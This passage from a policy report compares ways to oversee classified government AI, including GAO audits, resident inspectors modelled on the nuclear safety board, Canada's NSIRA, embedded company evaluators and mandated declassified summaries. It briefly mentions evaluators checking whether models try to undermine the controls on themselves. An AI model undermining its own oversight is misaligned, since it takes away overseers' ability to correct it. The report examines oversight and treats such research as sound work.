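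The Section 702 report supported the surveillance powers. Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, told people not to be fooled and pointed out that the board's only remaining member had served in Trump's first administration, according to Nextgov's *Single-member surveillance watchdog backs 702 powers, raising independence questions* (2026). The report may well be right about the program's value, but readers who cannot see the classified evidence have to rely on the independence of the people who saw it, and a board whose only member is from the president's party gives them little reason to do so.

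Under the Patel–Toomey proposal, a new authority with the same structure could therefore lose its quorum in a day. Congress could reduce the damage by allowing staff to keep inspecting and publishing without a quorum, giving the staff director a fixed term, and letting members stay until the Senate confirms their successors. None of these measures would stop a president from replacing everyone.

### Auditors from GAO

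GAO is harder for a president to control. Only Congress can remove its head, the Comptroller General, who serves a single 15-year term. GAO also has far more staff than the privacy board, including specialists in science and technology. In 2021 it published a framework for auditing AI, with questions about a system's data, performance, monitoring and management. It regularly audits secret weapons programs, and can give a committee a classified report and publish a shorter version.

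GAO's position in the intelligence agencies is much weaker. It largely stopped auditing the CIA in the early 1960s because the agency would not give it enough access. In 1988, the Justice Department argued that Congress had reserved oversight of intelligence for the intelligence committees, so GAO could not demand intelligence records. GAO disagrees but has little leverage, because it cannot sue for foreign intelligence records.

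In 2010, members of Congress proposed a bill that would have confirmed GAO's authority. The Obama administration threatened a veto, and Congress accepted a compromise that required the Director of National Intelligence to write a directive on GAO's access after consulting the Comptroller General. Intelligence Community Directive 114, issued in 2011, directs agencies to cooperate with GAO in general but rules out most reviews of "core" intelligence work, which covers collection operations, analysis and analytical techniques, counterintelligence operations, and intelligence funding.

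For AI, these exclusions cover most of what an overseer would want to see. A model that picks out intercepted calls for an analyst is part of collection, and one that drafts an assessment is surely an analytical technique. GAO could probably still examine how an agency bought the model, or whether it has enough trained staff to manage it, but its auditors might not find out how often the model was wrong.

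GAO has learned more where an intelligence agency also does ordinary police work. The FBI belongs to the intelligence community, yet GAO has examined its facial recognition tools several times. Patel recounts that in 2023 GAO found that almost none of the FBI agents who used Clearview AI, a tool that searches billions of photos copied from the internet, had been trained to use it. GAO could reach this finding without exposing a source or method, and similar questions about training would make sense for an NSA analyst or a targeting officer.

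Congress has not always used the access GAO does have. In 2008, Comptroller General David Walker told senators that GAO still had office space at the NSA but did not use it because nobody in Congress was asking for work there. An intelligence committee that wanted an audit of AI could start by asking GAO for one, and an intelligence agency would find it awkward to turn away auditors sent by its own overseers. For lasting access, Congress would have to change the law to let GAO examine core intelligence activities on behalf of the intelligence committees.

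GAO's independence also has a drawback, because Congress funds the agency and can cut its budget severely. In 2025 a House spending bill would have cut that budget by almost half, but the final law kept funding roughly level.

Inspectors general are closer to the programs, and some have made technical findings. A 2017 audit by the Homeland Security inspector general found that the department had not measured whether its social media screening programs worked. But the secretary of defense may, on national security grounds, stop the Pentagon's inspector general from auditing sensitive operational plans, intelligence or counterintelligence matters, provided Congress gets an explanation. Presidents can also fire inspectors general. In January 2025, Trump fired the Pentagon's and more than a dozen others, three days before he removed the privacy board's Democrats.

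### Inspectors at the nuclear weapons plants

The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board shows how overseers can work inside a secret program every day. Congress created it in 1988 because the Energy Department ran the plants that made nuclear weapons and also judged their safety itself, largely in secret. The president fills the board's five seats for five-year terms, with the Senate's consent. All members must be experts in nuclear safety, and no more than three may come from one party. The board has a staff of roughly 110, mostly engineers and scientists, and a budget of around $40 million a year.

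The law lets the board station its own employees at the department's sites. The board has placed resident inspectors at the Los Alamos laboratory in New Mexico, the Pantex plant in Texas, the Y-12 complex in Tennessee, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina, and Hanford in Washington State. Pantex assembles and dismantles warheads, so inspectors there need clearances for some of the government's most closely held information. Resident inspectors can walk through the buildings, attend safety meetings, read incident records and question workers.

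The inspectors send short, traditionally weekly reports to the board's headquarters, and the board publishes them after checking for classified and other protected information. In June 2020, for example, inspectors at Los Alamos reported that the laboratory had checked 15 workers for exposure after a glove was breached in a sealed workstation for handling plutonium. A reader can learn from such a report that equipment failed and how managers responded, without learning how to build a warhead.

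For larger problems, the board can make a formal recommendation, which works as follows:

1. The board sends a draft to the secretary of energy, who can comment on it.
2. The board publishes its final recommendation, apart from any classified content, and invites public comment.
3. The secretary must accept or reject the recommendation in writing, normally within 45 days, and publish the response.
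4. If the secretary rejects it and the board stands by it, the secretary must make a final decision and explain it to Congress.
5. If the secretary accepts it, the department must write a plan for carrying it out and complete the work within a year, or explain the delay to Congress.

The board also sends a recommendation to the president if the danger is imminent or severe. It cannot fine a contractor, close a building or order a repair. Its recommendations still carry some weight, because a secretary who ignores a published warning from nuclear engineers takes on much of the blame for any later accident. The secretary keeps the final decision, so the arrangement also avoids an obvious objection to giving outsiders control over weapons production.

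In May 2018 the Energy Department tried to narrow the board's access with Order 140.1. The order required officials and contractors to deal with the board through approved channels, and allowed the department to withhold drafts and other documents that preceded a decision. In the order, the department also interpreted public safety as the safety of people beyond the site boundary, which left out the workers inside, and restricted the board's role at facilities it considered less hazardous. The board objected that the order conflicted with its statute, and its members questioned department officials at public hearings. The board's staff also had trouble getting into some safety deliberations at Pantex.

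Congress sided with the board in the FY2020 NDAA. It replaced the department's duty to provide "ready" access with one to provide "prompt and unfettered" access, and stated that the board's concern with safety includes workers on the sites. The department issued a revised order in 2020. GAO recommended that the two agencies write down how they would cooperate, and they signed an agreement in 2022.

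The board's advantages in this dispute were that its right of access came from statute rather than the department's goodwill, it could complain in public, and the armed services committees already valued its reports. Getting the law changed still took about 19 months. In a fast-moving AI program, most of what inspectors wanted to see might have changed by then.

In 2017 the board's chairman, Sean Sullivan, privately proposed to the White House that the administration abolish it. He resigned the following year and the board survived, but it has had long periods with vacant seats, and it needs three members to make a formal recommendation. Resident inspectors give it some protection because they can still gather information and write reports while seats are empty.

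### What a resident AI inspector would do

The nuclear oversight model will need changes to work for AI. A plutonium facility stays in one place, and engineers largely agree on what an accident looks like. An AI model can run on several networks at once, its supplier may replace it overnight, and a bad recommendation may look exactly like a good one. Stationing an inspector wherever someone uses a chatbot would make little sense.

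Inspectors would be more useful in the office that manages the model and with a few of the model's most important users, such as a command that relies on Maven to find targets. They should have permanent access to the logs. They could run their own test cases on the version in use, compare the model's suggestions with what later proved true, and ask analysts how often they reject them. An inspector placed with Anthropic's classified customers could have read the Claude Gov risk scores that the company could not see.

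The inspectors' public reports could follow the nuclear example. Inspectors might report that a tool's error rate doubled after an update, or that an office ran an AI agent for two weeks without keeping logs, while leaving out the targets, the data and the location. Sometimes the error rate would be classified because an enemy could use it, but the inspectors could at least make public that they had found a serious fault and whether the agency had fixed it.

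Inspectors who spend years alongside the same officers may come to share their outlook. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which also places resident inspectors at civilian power reactors, limits how long one person may stay at a site, and Congress could require the same for AI programs. Recruitment is likely to be harder than for nuclear work, because people who can test frontier models earn very high salaries in industry and many would not want to wait months for a clearance.

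### Canada's review agency

Canada's National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA) has much broader authority to review secret programs than any body in the United States. Parliament created it in 2019, and it may review any national security or intelligence activity in any federal department. Before then, separate bodies reviewed the domestic spy service and the signals intelligence agency, and neither could follow an operation into another department. The cabinet appoints NSIRA's members for terms of up to five years, after the prime minister has consulted opposition leaders.

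NSIRA is entitled to any departmental information it considers relevant to a review, including privileged legal advice. The main exception is cabinet secrets. NSIRA chooses most of its own reviews and does not have to show a need to know for each file, which spares it many of the arguments that GAO has had with intelligence agencies. NSIRA's findings and recommendations are not binding.

In practice, access has depended on how departments provide it, and a legal right to "any information" helps much less if the people under review run the search. In its early annual reports, NSIRA complained of long delays at the Communications Security Establishment, the signals intelligence agency, and wanted to search that agency's records directly instead of relying on its staff to find them.

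NSIRA submits an annual report to the prime minister, who must have it placed before Parliament, and publishes edited versions of individual reviews. One of these reviews is a good guide to how it might handle AI. NSIRA examined how the border agency selects air passengers for closer checks, partly with automated rules based on combinations of traits and travel patterns. It found that the border agency could not always justify the traits it used, which created a risk of discrimination. An inspector reviewing a machine-learning model could likewise ask for evidence that a given feature predicts a threat.

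In early 2026 NSIRA notified ministers that it was reviewing the use and governance of AI across Canada's security agencies. The review matters for the American debate because one body is examining every agency under one legal right of access, whereas in the United States several bodies would each see a part. Canada's secret programs are far smaller, however, and the United States would need a much larger staff to conduct a comparable review.

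### Evaluators inside the AI companies

AI companies have recently given outsiders internal access, too. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company cannot publish everything relevant to safety, so it wants evaluators to examine the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. Anthropic had also signed a White House accord in which companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators.

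*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's conclusions, but the company can require redactions. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had used its redaction rights, and list important kinds of evidence it could not discuss.

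METR also published a judgment that Anthropic may not have welcomed. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's own early warning threshold for automated AI research.

OpenAI followed in November with narrower agreements. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They work in a secure on-site environment within an agreed scope, and the company has rules for disputes, conflicts of interest and publication. It can redact confidential information and ask for delays. The scopes vary:

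- Apollo Research has six people at the company for four months. They are examining whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors during training, testing and internal use, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026).
- Transluce has six weeks to review the company's internal tests for problems such as deception and manipulation, as Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains.

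OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside evaluators "employee level" access in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of evaluators but agrees that their access is much more restricted than promised. Apollo did secure the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work, so readers should at least know what it could not examine.

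These evaluators cannot examine a model once it is on a classified network, because a company has no power to clear METR's staff or show them what the Pentagon does with its software. The evaluators may find a dangerous tendency in a model before the government receives it, which is useful. They will learn less about a government version such as Claude Gov, and nothing about how an agency has connected it to its own databases and weapons.

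A cleared overseer could still borrow from their methods. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model just before release comes too late to catch many incidents, and that the danger often depends on the procedures around a model, such as whether monitoring covers every place it runs. The argument applies equally to a secret targeting system. METR has the right to disclose how far its conclusions rest on redacted evidence. A cleared board with a similar right could warn the public that its published evidence was incomplete, without revealing what was missing.

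### Independence, expertise and durability

The table compares the designs on the three qualities that differ most between them.

| Overseer | Independence | Expertise | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patel–Toomey authority | Outside the agencies, but the president would choose its members | Potentially strong, if Congress pays for it | Poor without protection from removals and vacancies |
| GAO | Works for Congress; the president cannot fire its head | Broad auditing skill and some AI specialists | Strong as an institution; weak access to intelligence agencies |
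| Resident inspectors on the nuclear model | Separate agency, with members the president appoints | Strong, because staff specialize and see daily work | Access survived a direct challenge; vacancies remain a problem |
| Canada's NSIRA | Outside the departments; cabinet appoints members | Wide knowledge of secret programs; AI review under way | Broad access in statute, with delays in practice |
| Evaluators at AI companies | Separate organizations, but each company sets the terms | Strongest on frontier models | Weak, because access depends on voluntary agreements |

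A new board like the privacy board looks like the riskiest choice for examining a hostile administration's secrets, because the president could remove its members when it mattered most. It might still do good work under an indifferent president. Most failures in AI programs will probably be ordinary ones, such as poor testing or missing logs, which give officials less reason to disable the board.

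Congress could make oversight more durable by placing resident inspectors within GAO, because the president could not remove their chief. The nuclear example suggests that the inspectors' daily presence would make up for GAO's slow audits. They would only examine and report, so commanders would keep control of operations. Congress would have to overturn the exclusions for core intelligence work and fund technical posts. It would also have to set a deadline for the executive branch to decide on inspectors' clearances, because an agency could otherwise keep them out by leaving their applications unanswered.

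The Pentagon would be the easier place to begin, because GAO already has good legal access there. A few inspectors could start with Maven and the networks that host the eight companies' models, under a statute that gave them the same "prompt and unfettered" access as the nuclear board. Extending the arrangement to the NSA or CIA would need the support of the intelligence committees, which have sometimes closely guarded their own oversight role.

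## Can agencies be made to publish declassified summaries?

Congress can make agencies publish something about their secret programs, but controlling how much they reveal has been much harder. A declassified summary is a public account of a classified matter that omits the protected details. Since 2007, agencies have generally disclosed more when a law required particular figures or existing documents than when it required them to describe their own programs, which is mostly what the AI bills of 2026 would do.

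### Five ways to write the requirement

An agency can send an unclassified report to a committee, but nobody has to release it to the public unless the law also requires publication. The table lists Congress's main options.

| Form | What the agency must produce | Duty to publish | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classified report | A secret report | None | S. 4615, section 705 |
| Unclassified report with a classified annex | A main text without secrets, plus a secret attachment if necessary | Only if the law adds one | S. 4615, section 702; data mining reports; the Khashoggi report |
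| Parallel versions | A secret report and an unclassified one on the same subject | Yes, in S. 4402 | S. 4402 |
| Statistics | Counts that the law specifies | Yes, in both examples | Surveillance statistics; civilian casualty reports |
| Declassification review | An existing document with the secrets removed | Yes, as far as practicable | Surveillance court opinions |

Adam Schiff's U.S. Senate bill, S. 4402, would require a public version from the Justice Department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), but it does not specify which of the required details that version must include or when officials must post it. They could arguably comply with a single page stating that several agencies use AI and follow the law.

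Section 705 of S. 4615, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would keep its reports on novel uses of AI classified. Elsewhere, the bill calls for unclassified reports, with optional classified annexes, on AI in targeting and on the risks of exporting AI technology. A report on new translation software would therefore be entirely classified, even though the main text of a report on lethal strikes would not be.

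Section 705 may not require a public version of its reports because they cover plans, and an adversary could prepare for a capability it learned about a year in advance. That risk is a good reason to delay publication, but a weak reason to rule it out permanently. Classified papers that go to Congress tend to stay secret. In 2014, FAS noted that no classified annex to an annual intelligence bill had ever been declassified. Congress could require a public version of each section 705 report a year or two later, when the agencies would have adopted or dropped the tools.

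### The data mining reports

The closest forerunner of a public AI report is the Federal Agency Data Mining Reporting Act of 2007. Four years earlier, the public had learned of Total Information Awareness, a Pentagon project to search combined government and commercial records for signs of terrorism. Congress shut the project down. When Feingold (2007) introduced the reporting bill in the Senate, he warned that agencies might search indiscriminately through the records of millions of Americans for suspicious patterns.

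The act requires every agency that uses or develops data mining to report to Congress each year and make the report public. For each activity, the agency must thoroughly describe the technology, the sources of data and the basis for treating a pattern as suspicious. It must also assess how well the activity works and how it affects privacy. Classified details, sensitive police information and trade secrets go into an annex that only certain committees may see.

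These requirements are demanding, but the U.S. Code defines data mining narrowly. The definition covers only searches for a "predictive pattern or anomaly" that indicates terrorist or criminal activity. It excludes searches that start from a particular person and searches whose sole purpose is to detect fraud against the government or protect government computers. The act would therefore cover a program that flagged anyone whose travel resembled a terrorist's, but not one that started with a suspect's phone number and mapped the suspect's contacts.

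ODNI has relied heavily on this distinction. According to FAS (2010), its third report contained little new information because ODNI considered such "link analysis" outside the definition. In its report for 2011, ODNI stated that it had done no data mining, though it voluntarily described some related programs (KDnuggets (2012)). ODNI's *2024 Data Mining Report* (2026) reached the same conclusion. It described one activity at the National Counterterrorism Center and put another, at the counterintelligence center, in a classified annex.

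The public description of the first activity raises doubts about that conclusion. When the counterterrorism center receives a general warning, its analysts narrow the available data using what they know about the people usually behind such threats and how they travel and communicate. They then compare the results with the center's terrorism records. ODNI likens this to link analysis but acknowledges that the rules permit "pattern-based assessment". At least some of this work seems close to what Congress wanted reported.

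ODNI's *2021–2023 Data Mining Report* does identify one program that met the definition, a research project on software that recognizes activities in video from several cameras. The researchers used hired actors or hid people's faces, and did not try to identify anyone. ODNI thus applied the label to a harmless experiment but not to an operational counterterrorism method. The document also combined three yearly reports, so its account of 2021 was at least two years old when it appeared.

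The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC, 2025) reviewed 29 reports, most of them from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the Department of Homeland Security. It found that ODNI had only twice considered itself obliged to report an active program. ODNI excluded a video research program in 2017 and 2018 because it did not identify individuals, then reported it in 2019 although the description had barely changed. For the same reason, ODNI excluded a second program, which looked for changes in communications before events such as terrorist attacks.

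EPIC argues that the act has no such requirement. The wording gives ODNI a little support, since it refers to activity "on the part of any individual or individuals," but ODNI did not apply its own reading consistently. EPIC concedes that ODNI was entitled to exclude at least one program that began with known identities. The shortfall is therefore due partly to the act's narrow definition and partly to how liberally ODNI used it to exclude programs.

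Even the reports that agencies did publish often lacked detail. EPIC found that at least seven ODNI reports gave no criteria for what counted as suspicious, and at least five did not discuss whether the programs worked. In 2018, ODNI copied one description from the previous year, including a typo. Homeland Security's reports were much longer, usually more than 60 pages, but often referred readers to other documents instead of explaining the technology.

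### What the NSA left in

The NSA interpreted the same definition very differently. Its report for fiscal year 2017 covered the same six data mining activities as the year before. The public part was less than 500 words, and the classified annex was 28 pages. The NSA (2021) released both parts, with heavy redactions, in response to a Freedom of Information Act request that the writer Russ Kick made in July 2016.

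According to the public part, the NSA studied the behavior of known groups to find unknown members. Censors removed nearly everything in the annex about the technology, the data and how well each activity worked. They left in most of the laws and safeguards, including a general five-year limit on keeping data. They also left in the purpose of several activities, one of which was to find people who might be involved in terrorism, human trafficking, cyberattacks or drug-funded terrorism.

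A reader can therefore learn what the NSA wanted to do and which rules it followed, but not whether the programs found any terrorists. Much of the missing material may deserve to stay secret, but the NSA could perhaps have rated each activity as effective, doubtful or unproven without revealing how it worked. An AI law should try hardest to get findings on effectiveness published, because a tool that does not work is hard to justify whatever its safeguards.

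### Agencies that published nothing

Homeland Security stopped publishing its reports in 2020. It released a combined report for 2020 and 2021 only after EPIC requested it in June 2023. By November 2025, it had not published the reports for 2022 or 2023, though it had said it was working on them.

The public could not tell whether other agencies had complied. The Drug Enforcement Administration would neither confirm nor deny that it had any data mining reports, and EPIC successfully appealed that answer. The FBI said it found none. EPIC suspects that the FBI should have reported some of its programs. That is plausible, but the act does not cover searches that begin with a named suspect, as FBI investigations often do.

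The act has no penalty for missing or inadequate reports. EPIC suggests restricting money for data mining until an agency reports properly. It also wants agencies to announce publicly when they send Congress a secret annex and to describe the contents in general terms. These announcements would take almost no effort, and the CIA and Homeland Security have already issued some. They would let the public distinguish a late report from a secret one.

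EPIC would also widen the definition to include some searches that start with a person. An AI law would need an even broader definition, because a model that picks out enemy tanks does not search for terrorists or criminals, and a chatbot that summarizes intercepted messages may not search for a pattern at all. Congress could avoid most disputes about which systems the law includes by covering every AI system on a classified network except routine office tools.

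### Releasing the surveillance court's opinions

Congress had more success requiring agencies to release documents they had not written. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court acknowledged in 2007 that some of its legally important decisions remained secret. *Surveillance Court Orders Prove Hard to Declassify* (Aftergood, 2013) reports that ODNI and the Justice Department began trying to declassify them in 2010 but had released none by January 2013. A senior intelligence official told Aftergood that "we tried," but that removing the secrets left no intelligible text of any consequence.

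Five months later, Edward Snowden's leaks began. The government soon released many of the court's opinions, and large parts of them were understandable. The official may have been sincere, since the leaks had made some of the secrets pointless to protect. But the episode is a good reason to doubt an agency that claims it can publish nothing useful about a program.

The USA FREEDOM Act of 2015 made such releases mandatory. The Director of National Intelligence must review each opinion that contains a significant interpretation of the law and publish it "to the greatest extent practicable", according to the U.S. Code's *Declassification of significant decisions, orders, and opinions*. The Director may redact parts of the opinion. The Director may also waive publication to protect national security, but the attorney general must then prepare a public, unclassified summary of what the court decided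 about the law.

This waiver is better than the usual exception for secrets because the agency still has to publish something. It may also weaken the constitutional objection, described in the Congressional Research Service's *Reform of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Courts*, that a forced release could override the president's classification decisions.

The duty had two gaps. The government maintained that it did not apply to opinions from before the act, as The Intercept (2016) reported, though officials said they were reviewing those anyway. The 2019 text also set no deadline. Congress has since required officials to finish each review within 180 days of starting it. Because the court's decision does not start the 180 days, officials could still cause delays by starting a review late.

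The public has learned a good deal from the released opinions. In May 2023, for example, the government released an opinion that the court had issued 13 months earlier. It showed that FBI staff had improperly searched data collected under the Section 702 surveillance law for people arrested during the racial justice protests of 2020 and for more than 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The opinion had many redactions, but readers could still understand what had gone wrong.

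Patel argues that these releases put the public in a much better position to judge whether surveillance was legal, and that they suggest agencies could disclose more about national security AI than people commonly assume. She adds that preparing disclosures would strengthen an agency's internal overseers, because they would almost certainly have to take part.

The opinions are probably so informative because judges wrote them to decide real disputes. An official who writes a public report about their own program has good reason to be vague. For AI, Congress could therefore require declassification reviews of documents that already have a working purpose, such as test results, legal approvals and inspector general audits. An agency would struggle to make these documents vague because its own staff need to use them.

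Patel also wants Congress to require declassification review of important surveillance court opinions on AI. The 2015 act already covers some of these, but only those that interpret the law in a significant way. It might not cover an opinion that approved an AI tool under existing rules or recorded that the tool had made many mistakes.

### What yearly statistics reveal

The USA FREEDOM Act also requires yearly statistics on surveillance. ODNI had begun publishing such figures in 2014, and its *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) covers 2025. Anyone can compare the reports and see how the number of Section 702 targets has grown, although the targets' names remain secret. The government had 129,080 targets in 2017, according to HSToday's *ODNI Releases Annual Transparency Report on Use of National Security Authorities*, and nearly 300,000 in 2024. ODNI reported another increase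 for 2025.

However, the act exempted the FBI from counting its searches for information about Americans, which kept the most important number out of the early reports. The FBI's figure first appeared in the report for 2021 and was as high as 3.4 million searches, far more than any other agency's. It became a major argument in the debate over renewing Section 702, and publishing it probably added to the pressure for change. For 2023 the FBI reported about 57,000 searches, after it had tightened its rules and changed its counting method.

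Statistics are less useful when the agency has to discover its own mistakes. The FY2018 NDAA required the Pentagon to report by May 1 each year on civilians killed or injured in US military operations, and Congress later required it to publish the unclassified part. For 2020, the Pentagon reported that its forces had killed about 23 civilians. Airwars, a group that collects local reports of civilian harm, counted at least 102. Some of the gap may come from false or unclear local reports, but some probably comes from how the military investigates.

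For example, a strike in Baghuz, Syria, in March 2019 killed dozens of people, some of them civilians, but the military did not publicly acknowledge it until The New York Times investigated it in 2021. By then, the Pentagon had long since published its yearly report for 2019. Reports can also be late. The one for 2021 came out in September 2022, almost five months after the deadline.

A count of AI errors would have the same problem. An agency that rarely checks a model's output will find few mistakes and may look better than one that checks carefully. Congress should therefore require agencies to publish how many outputs they checked as well as how many errors they found. Three errors in 20 checks would be alarming, while 30 in 20,000 might be tolerable.

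### The Khashoggi report

The clearest case of an agency refusing to publish a summary involved the murder of Jamal Khashoggi, a Saudi journalist who lived in the United States and wrote for The Washington Post. Saudi agents killed him in their country's consulate in Istanbul in October 2018. In the FY2020 NDAA, which became law on December 20, 2019, Congress gave the Director of National Intelligence 30 days to report on which Saudi officials were responsible.

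The law called for an unclassified report with an optional classified annex. It also required the Director to identify the people responsible and include their names in the unclassified part, unless the Director determined that naming them would undermine intelligence sources and methods or threaten national security.

In February 2020, ODNI sent Congress a classified annex and said it could not provide anything more in unclassified form. Congress had asked for a public report, with the annex only as an attachment. Senator Ron Wyden and others objected, but the law gave them no way to force the Director to publish.

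A year later, the new Director, Avril Haines, published a short report after promising at her confirmation hearing to obey the law. It stated that Saudi Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had approved an operation to capture or kill Khashoggi. It gave three main reasons for this conclusion: his control over decisions in the kingdom, the involvement of a close adviser and members of his bodyguard, and his support for violence against critics abroad. It also named 18 people who had taken part in, ordered or otherwise been responsible for the killing. ODNI left out the underlying intelligence, such as any intercepted messages.

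The report came more than 13 months after the deadline. By then the administration had changed, though the law and the basic facts of the murder were the same. President Trump had publicly defended the crown prince, while President Biden had promised a harder line. Sources and methods may have been a real concern in 2020, but the later report suggests that officials could have stated their conclusion without revealing them.

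Congress was right to ask specifically who was responsible, and the eventual answer was brief but useful. An AI law could ask equally specific questions, such as whether any classified AI system had contributed to a civilian's death. It should also set a consequence for an agency that decides it can publish nothing. The law could require the agency's head to sign a public statement saying so and send the full report to an inspector general, who would check whether the decision was justified.

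### A sample AI summary

President Biden's 2024 memorandum required the officials who oversaw national security AI to write yearly reports and release unclassified versions as far as practicable. President Trump ended that requirement when he rescinded the memorandum in June 2026. Patel had also suggested that agencies publish unclassified summaries of their AI inventories, and noted that Homeland Security and the FBI already disclose similar information about some of their less secret systems.

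The following sample shows what such a summary could contain. It is an illustration: the agency, its systems and all the figures are invented.

This invented example illustrates a declassified AI summary for fiscal year 2028: "The agency uses 46 classified AI systems, up from 31 last year. Of these, 19 translate or summarize material, 14 sort images or signals, 8 suggest people or places for closer attention, and 5 do other work. Eleven of the 46 have high-impact uses. The agency began using one of these before lawyers had finished reviewing it, and suspended it for six weeks. Testers from outside the program offices examined 9 of the 11 high-impact systems and found that 2 fell below the agency's standard. The agency withdrew one and restricted the other. It replaced the underlying model in 13 of the 46 systems and retested 12 of those before use. Staff must check the output of 10 high-impact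 systems before anyone acts on it, while the remaining one blocks cyberattacks automatically. Four systems can search raw surveillance data that may include Americans' communications. Staff checked 12,000 outputs from high-impact systems and found 7 serious errors. Officials had acted on 2 of them, and the inspector general is investigating both. Three suppliers asked for limits on how the agency may use their models, and the agency accepted limits from 2 of them. Information withheld from this summary is in a 52-page annex, which the agency sent to the intelligence committees on January 15, 2029. The annex identifies every system and gives its supplier, data sources and error rate."

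This summary would fit on about one page, yet a journalist or a member of Congress could use it to ask good questions, such as why the agency used one new model without retesting it and what happened to the two high-impact systems that outside testers did not examine. The public could also learn from the contract figures that there was a dispute like the one between Anthropic and the Pentagon, though not its details.

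The sample leaves out each model's error rate because an adversary could exploit it. If an enemy knew that a program often missed trucks under netting, it would hide more of its trucks that way. The total number of systems is less sensitive, and the Pentagon already advertises its use of AI on classified networks. A small agency might still reveal too much by publishing exact figures. It could publish ranges instead, as the USA FREEDOM Act allows companies to do when reporting how many surveillance orders they have received.

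To get a summary like this, Congress should list the figures in the law and set a date for publishing them. An agency that left out a figure should have to say which one and give a general reason. An agency that thought it had nothing to report should have to say so publicly and explain how it read the definition, so that outsiders could challenge a reading like ODNI's. The law could also withhold money for new high-impact systems until the summary appeared, with an exception for emergencies.

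The public would still have to trust the figures. An agency could record a serious error as a minor one, or count several systems as one. A cleared auditor with access to the annex and the logs could check a sample of the entries each year and publish a sentence or two on whether the summary was accurate.

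## Were earlier duties to inform committees about secret programs obeyed?

Since 1980, the executive branch has hidden at least two secret programs from the committees that had a right to know about them, one for about ten months and the other for about eight years. In other cases, the committees got the information late, or got it and shared too little of it with other members. Congress once had a committee that was very well informed about a secret technology, but it grew too close to the agency it oversaw. These cases don't show how often agencies comply, because failures are much more likely to become public than routine compliance is.

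### Atomic energy, 1946–1977

The duty to keep Congress "fully and currently informed" began with nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 put a new civilian Atomic Energy Commission in charge of the nuclear program. It also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine senators and nine representatives, and ordered the commission to keep the committee fully and currently informed of its activities. In 1954, Congress extended the duty to the Department of Defense's atomic work and required every other agency to give the committee any information it requested on the subject.

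The committee had unusual means of enforcing these duties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations*. It had about 20 staff at a time when the law limited most committees to four professionals and six clerks. Its senators held the confirmation hearings for new commissioners. From 1951, the commission had to lay certain decisions before the committee for 30 days, beginning with plans to share secret atomic data with other countries. This gave the committee time to block them. From 1955, the committee also wrote yearly bills authorizing parts of the commission's work, and by 1963 those bills covered all of it.

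Other members of Congress knew far less. Senator Stuart Symington, a Missouri Democrat, served on the Armed Services Committee for 18 years but did not know how many nuclear weapons the military had, or where they were, until he joined the joint committee in 1971. The military had refused to tell his Foreign Relations subcommittee where it kept nuclear weapons overseas.

Some members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy also inspected NATO bases in Europe in November and December 1960. American law required US forces to keep control of their nuclear weapons there unless fighting broke out, but the committee thought this control was "fictional", according to a State Department paper held by the National Security Archive, a research group at George Washington University. The Pentagon would probably not have described its own safeguards that way in a routine report. The inspectors recommended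 electronic devices to improve control of the weapons, and the executive branch later asked for $23.3 million to develop and produce them, according to a letter from the committee. By then the committee wanted the military to try the devices in service before installing them on every weapon.

Officials did not always cooperate. Lewis Strauss, who became chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission in 1953, withheld some information because he believed sharing it would compromise his confidential advice to President Eisenhower. In *The JCAE and The Civilian Control of Atomic Energy*, Ramey recalls a dispute over an attempt to suppress unclassified information showing that fallout was somewhat more hazardous than people had thought.

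But Strauss's secrecy hurt his career. He declined another term in 1958 after years of conflict with the committee. His successor had to promise to run the commission as the committee's members wanted before they would confirm him. In 1959 the Senate narrowly rejected Strauss as secretary of commerce, after Clinton Anderson, the joint committee's chairman, campaigned against him. Few officials who have withheld information from the intelligence committees have faced comparable consequences.

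The joint committee's record also has a serious flaw, which is that its members strongly supported nuclear power and often took part in the commission's decisions before they were final. Craig Hosmer, a Republican member, complained in 1960 that he could not always tell which decisions belonged to the committee and which to the commission. Symington was shocked at how much influence Admiral Hyman Rickover, who led the Navy's nuclear submarine program, had within the committee. In 1976, the advocacy group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry."

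A committee that helps make an agency's decisions is in a poor position to criticize them later. The joint committee also kept its information from the rest of Congress, so few other members knew enough to challenge it. The same could happen with AI if a small committee that saw every classified model became the technology's main supporter in Congress.

Congress abolished the joint committee in 1977, but a U.S. Code provision from that year required the secretary of energy and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to keep the relevant committees fully and currently informed. Congress had also given the new intelligence committees the same right to be informed. In 2004, the Congressional Research Service asked whether those committees were failing to use that right properly or whether the wording had lost its earlier force.

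The joint committee's other powers seem to explain most of the difference. Congress could restore some of them, such as a larger technical staff, but not the veto that let the committee block decisions, because the Supreme Court struck down that type of veto in 1983. Congress can still make an agency wait 30 days before acting, but it must now pass a law to stop the action.

### Nicaragua and the Iran arms sales, 1984–1986

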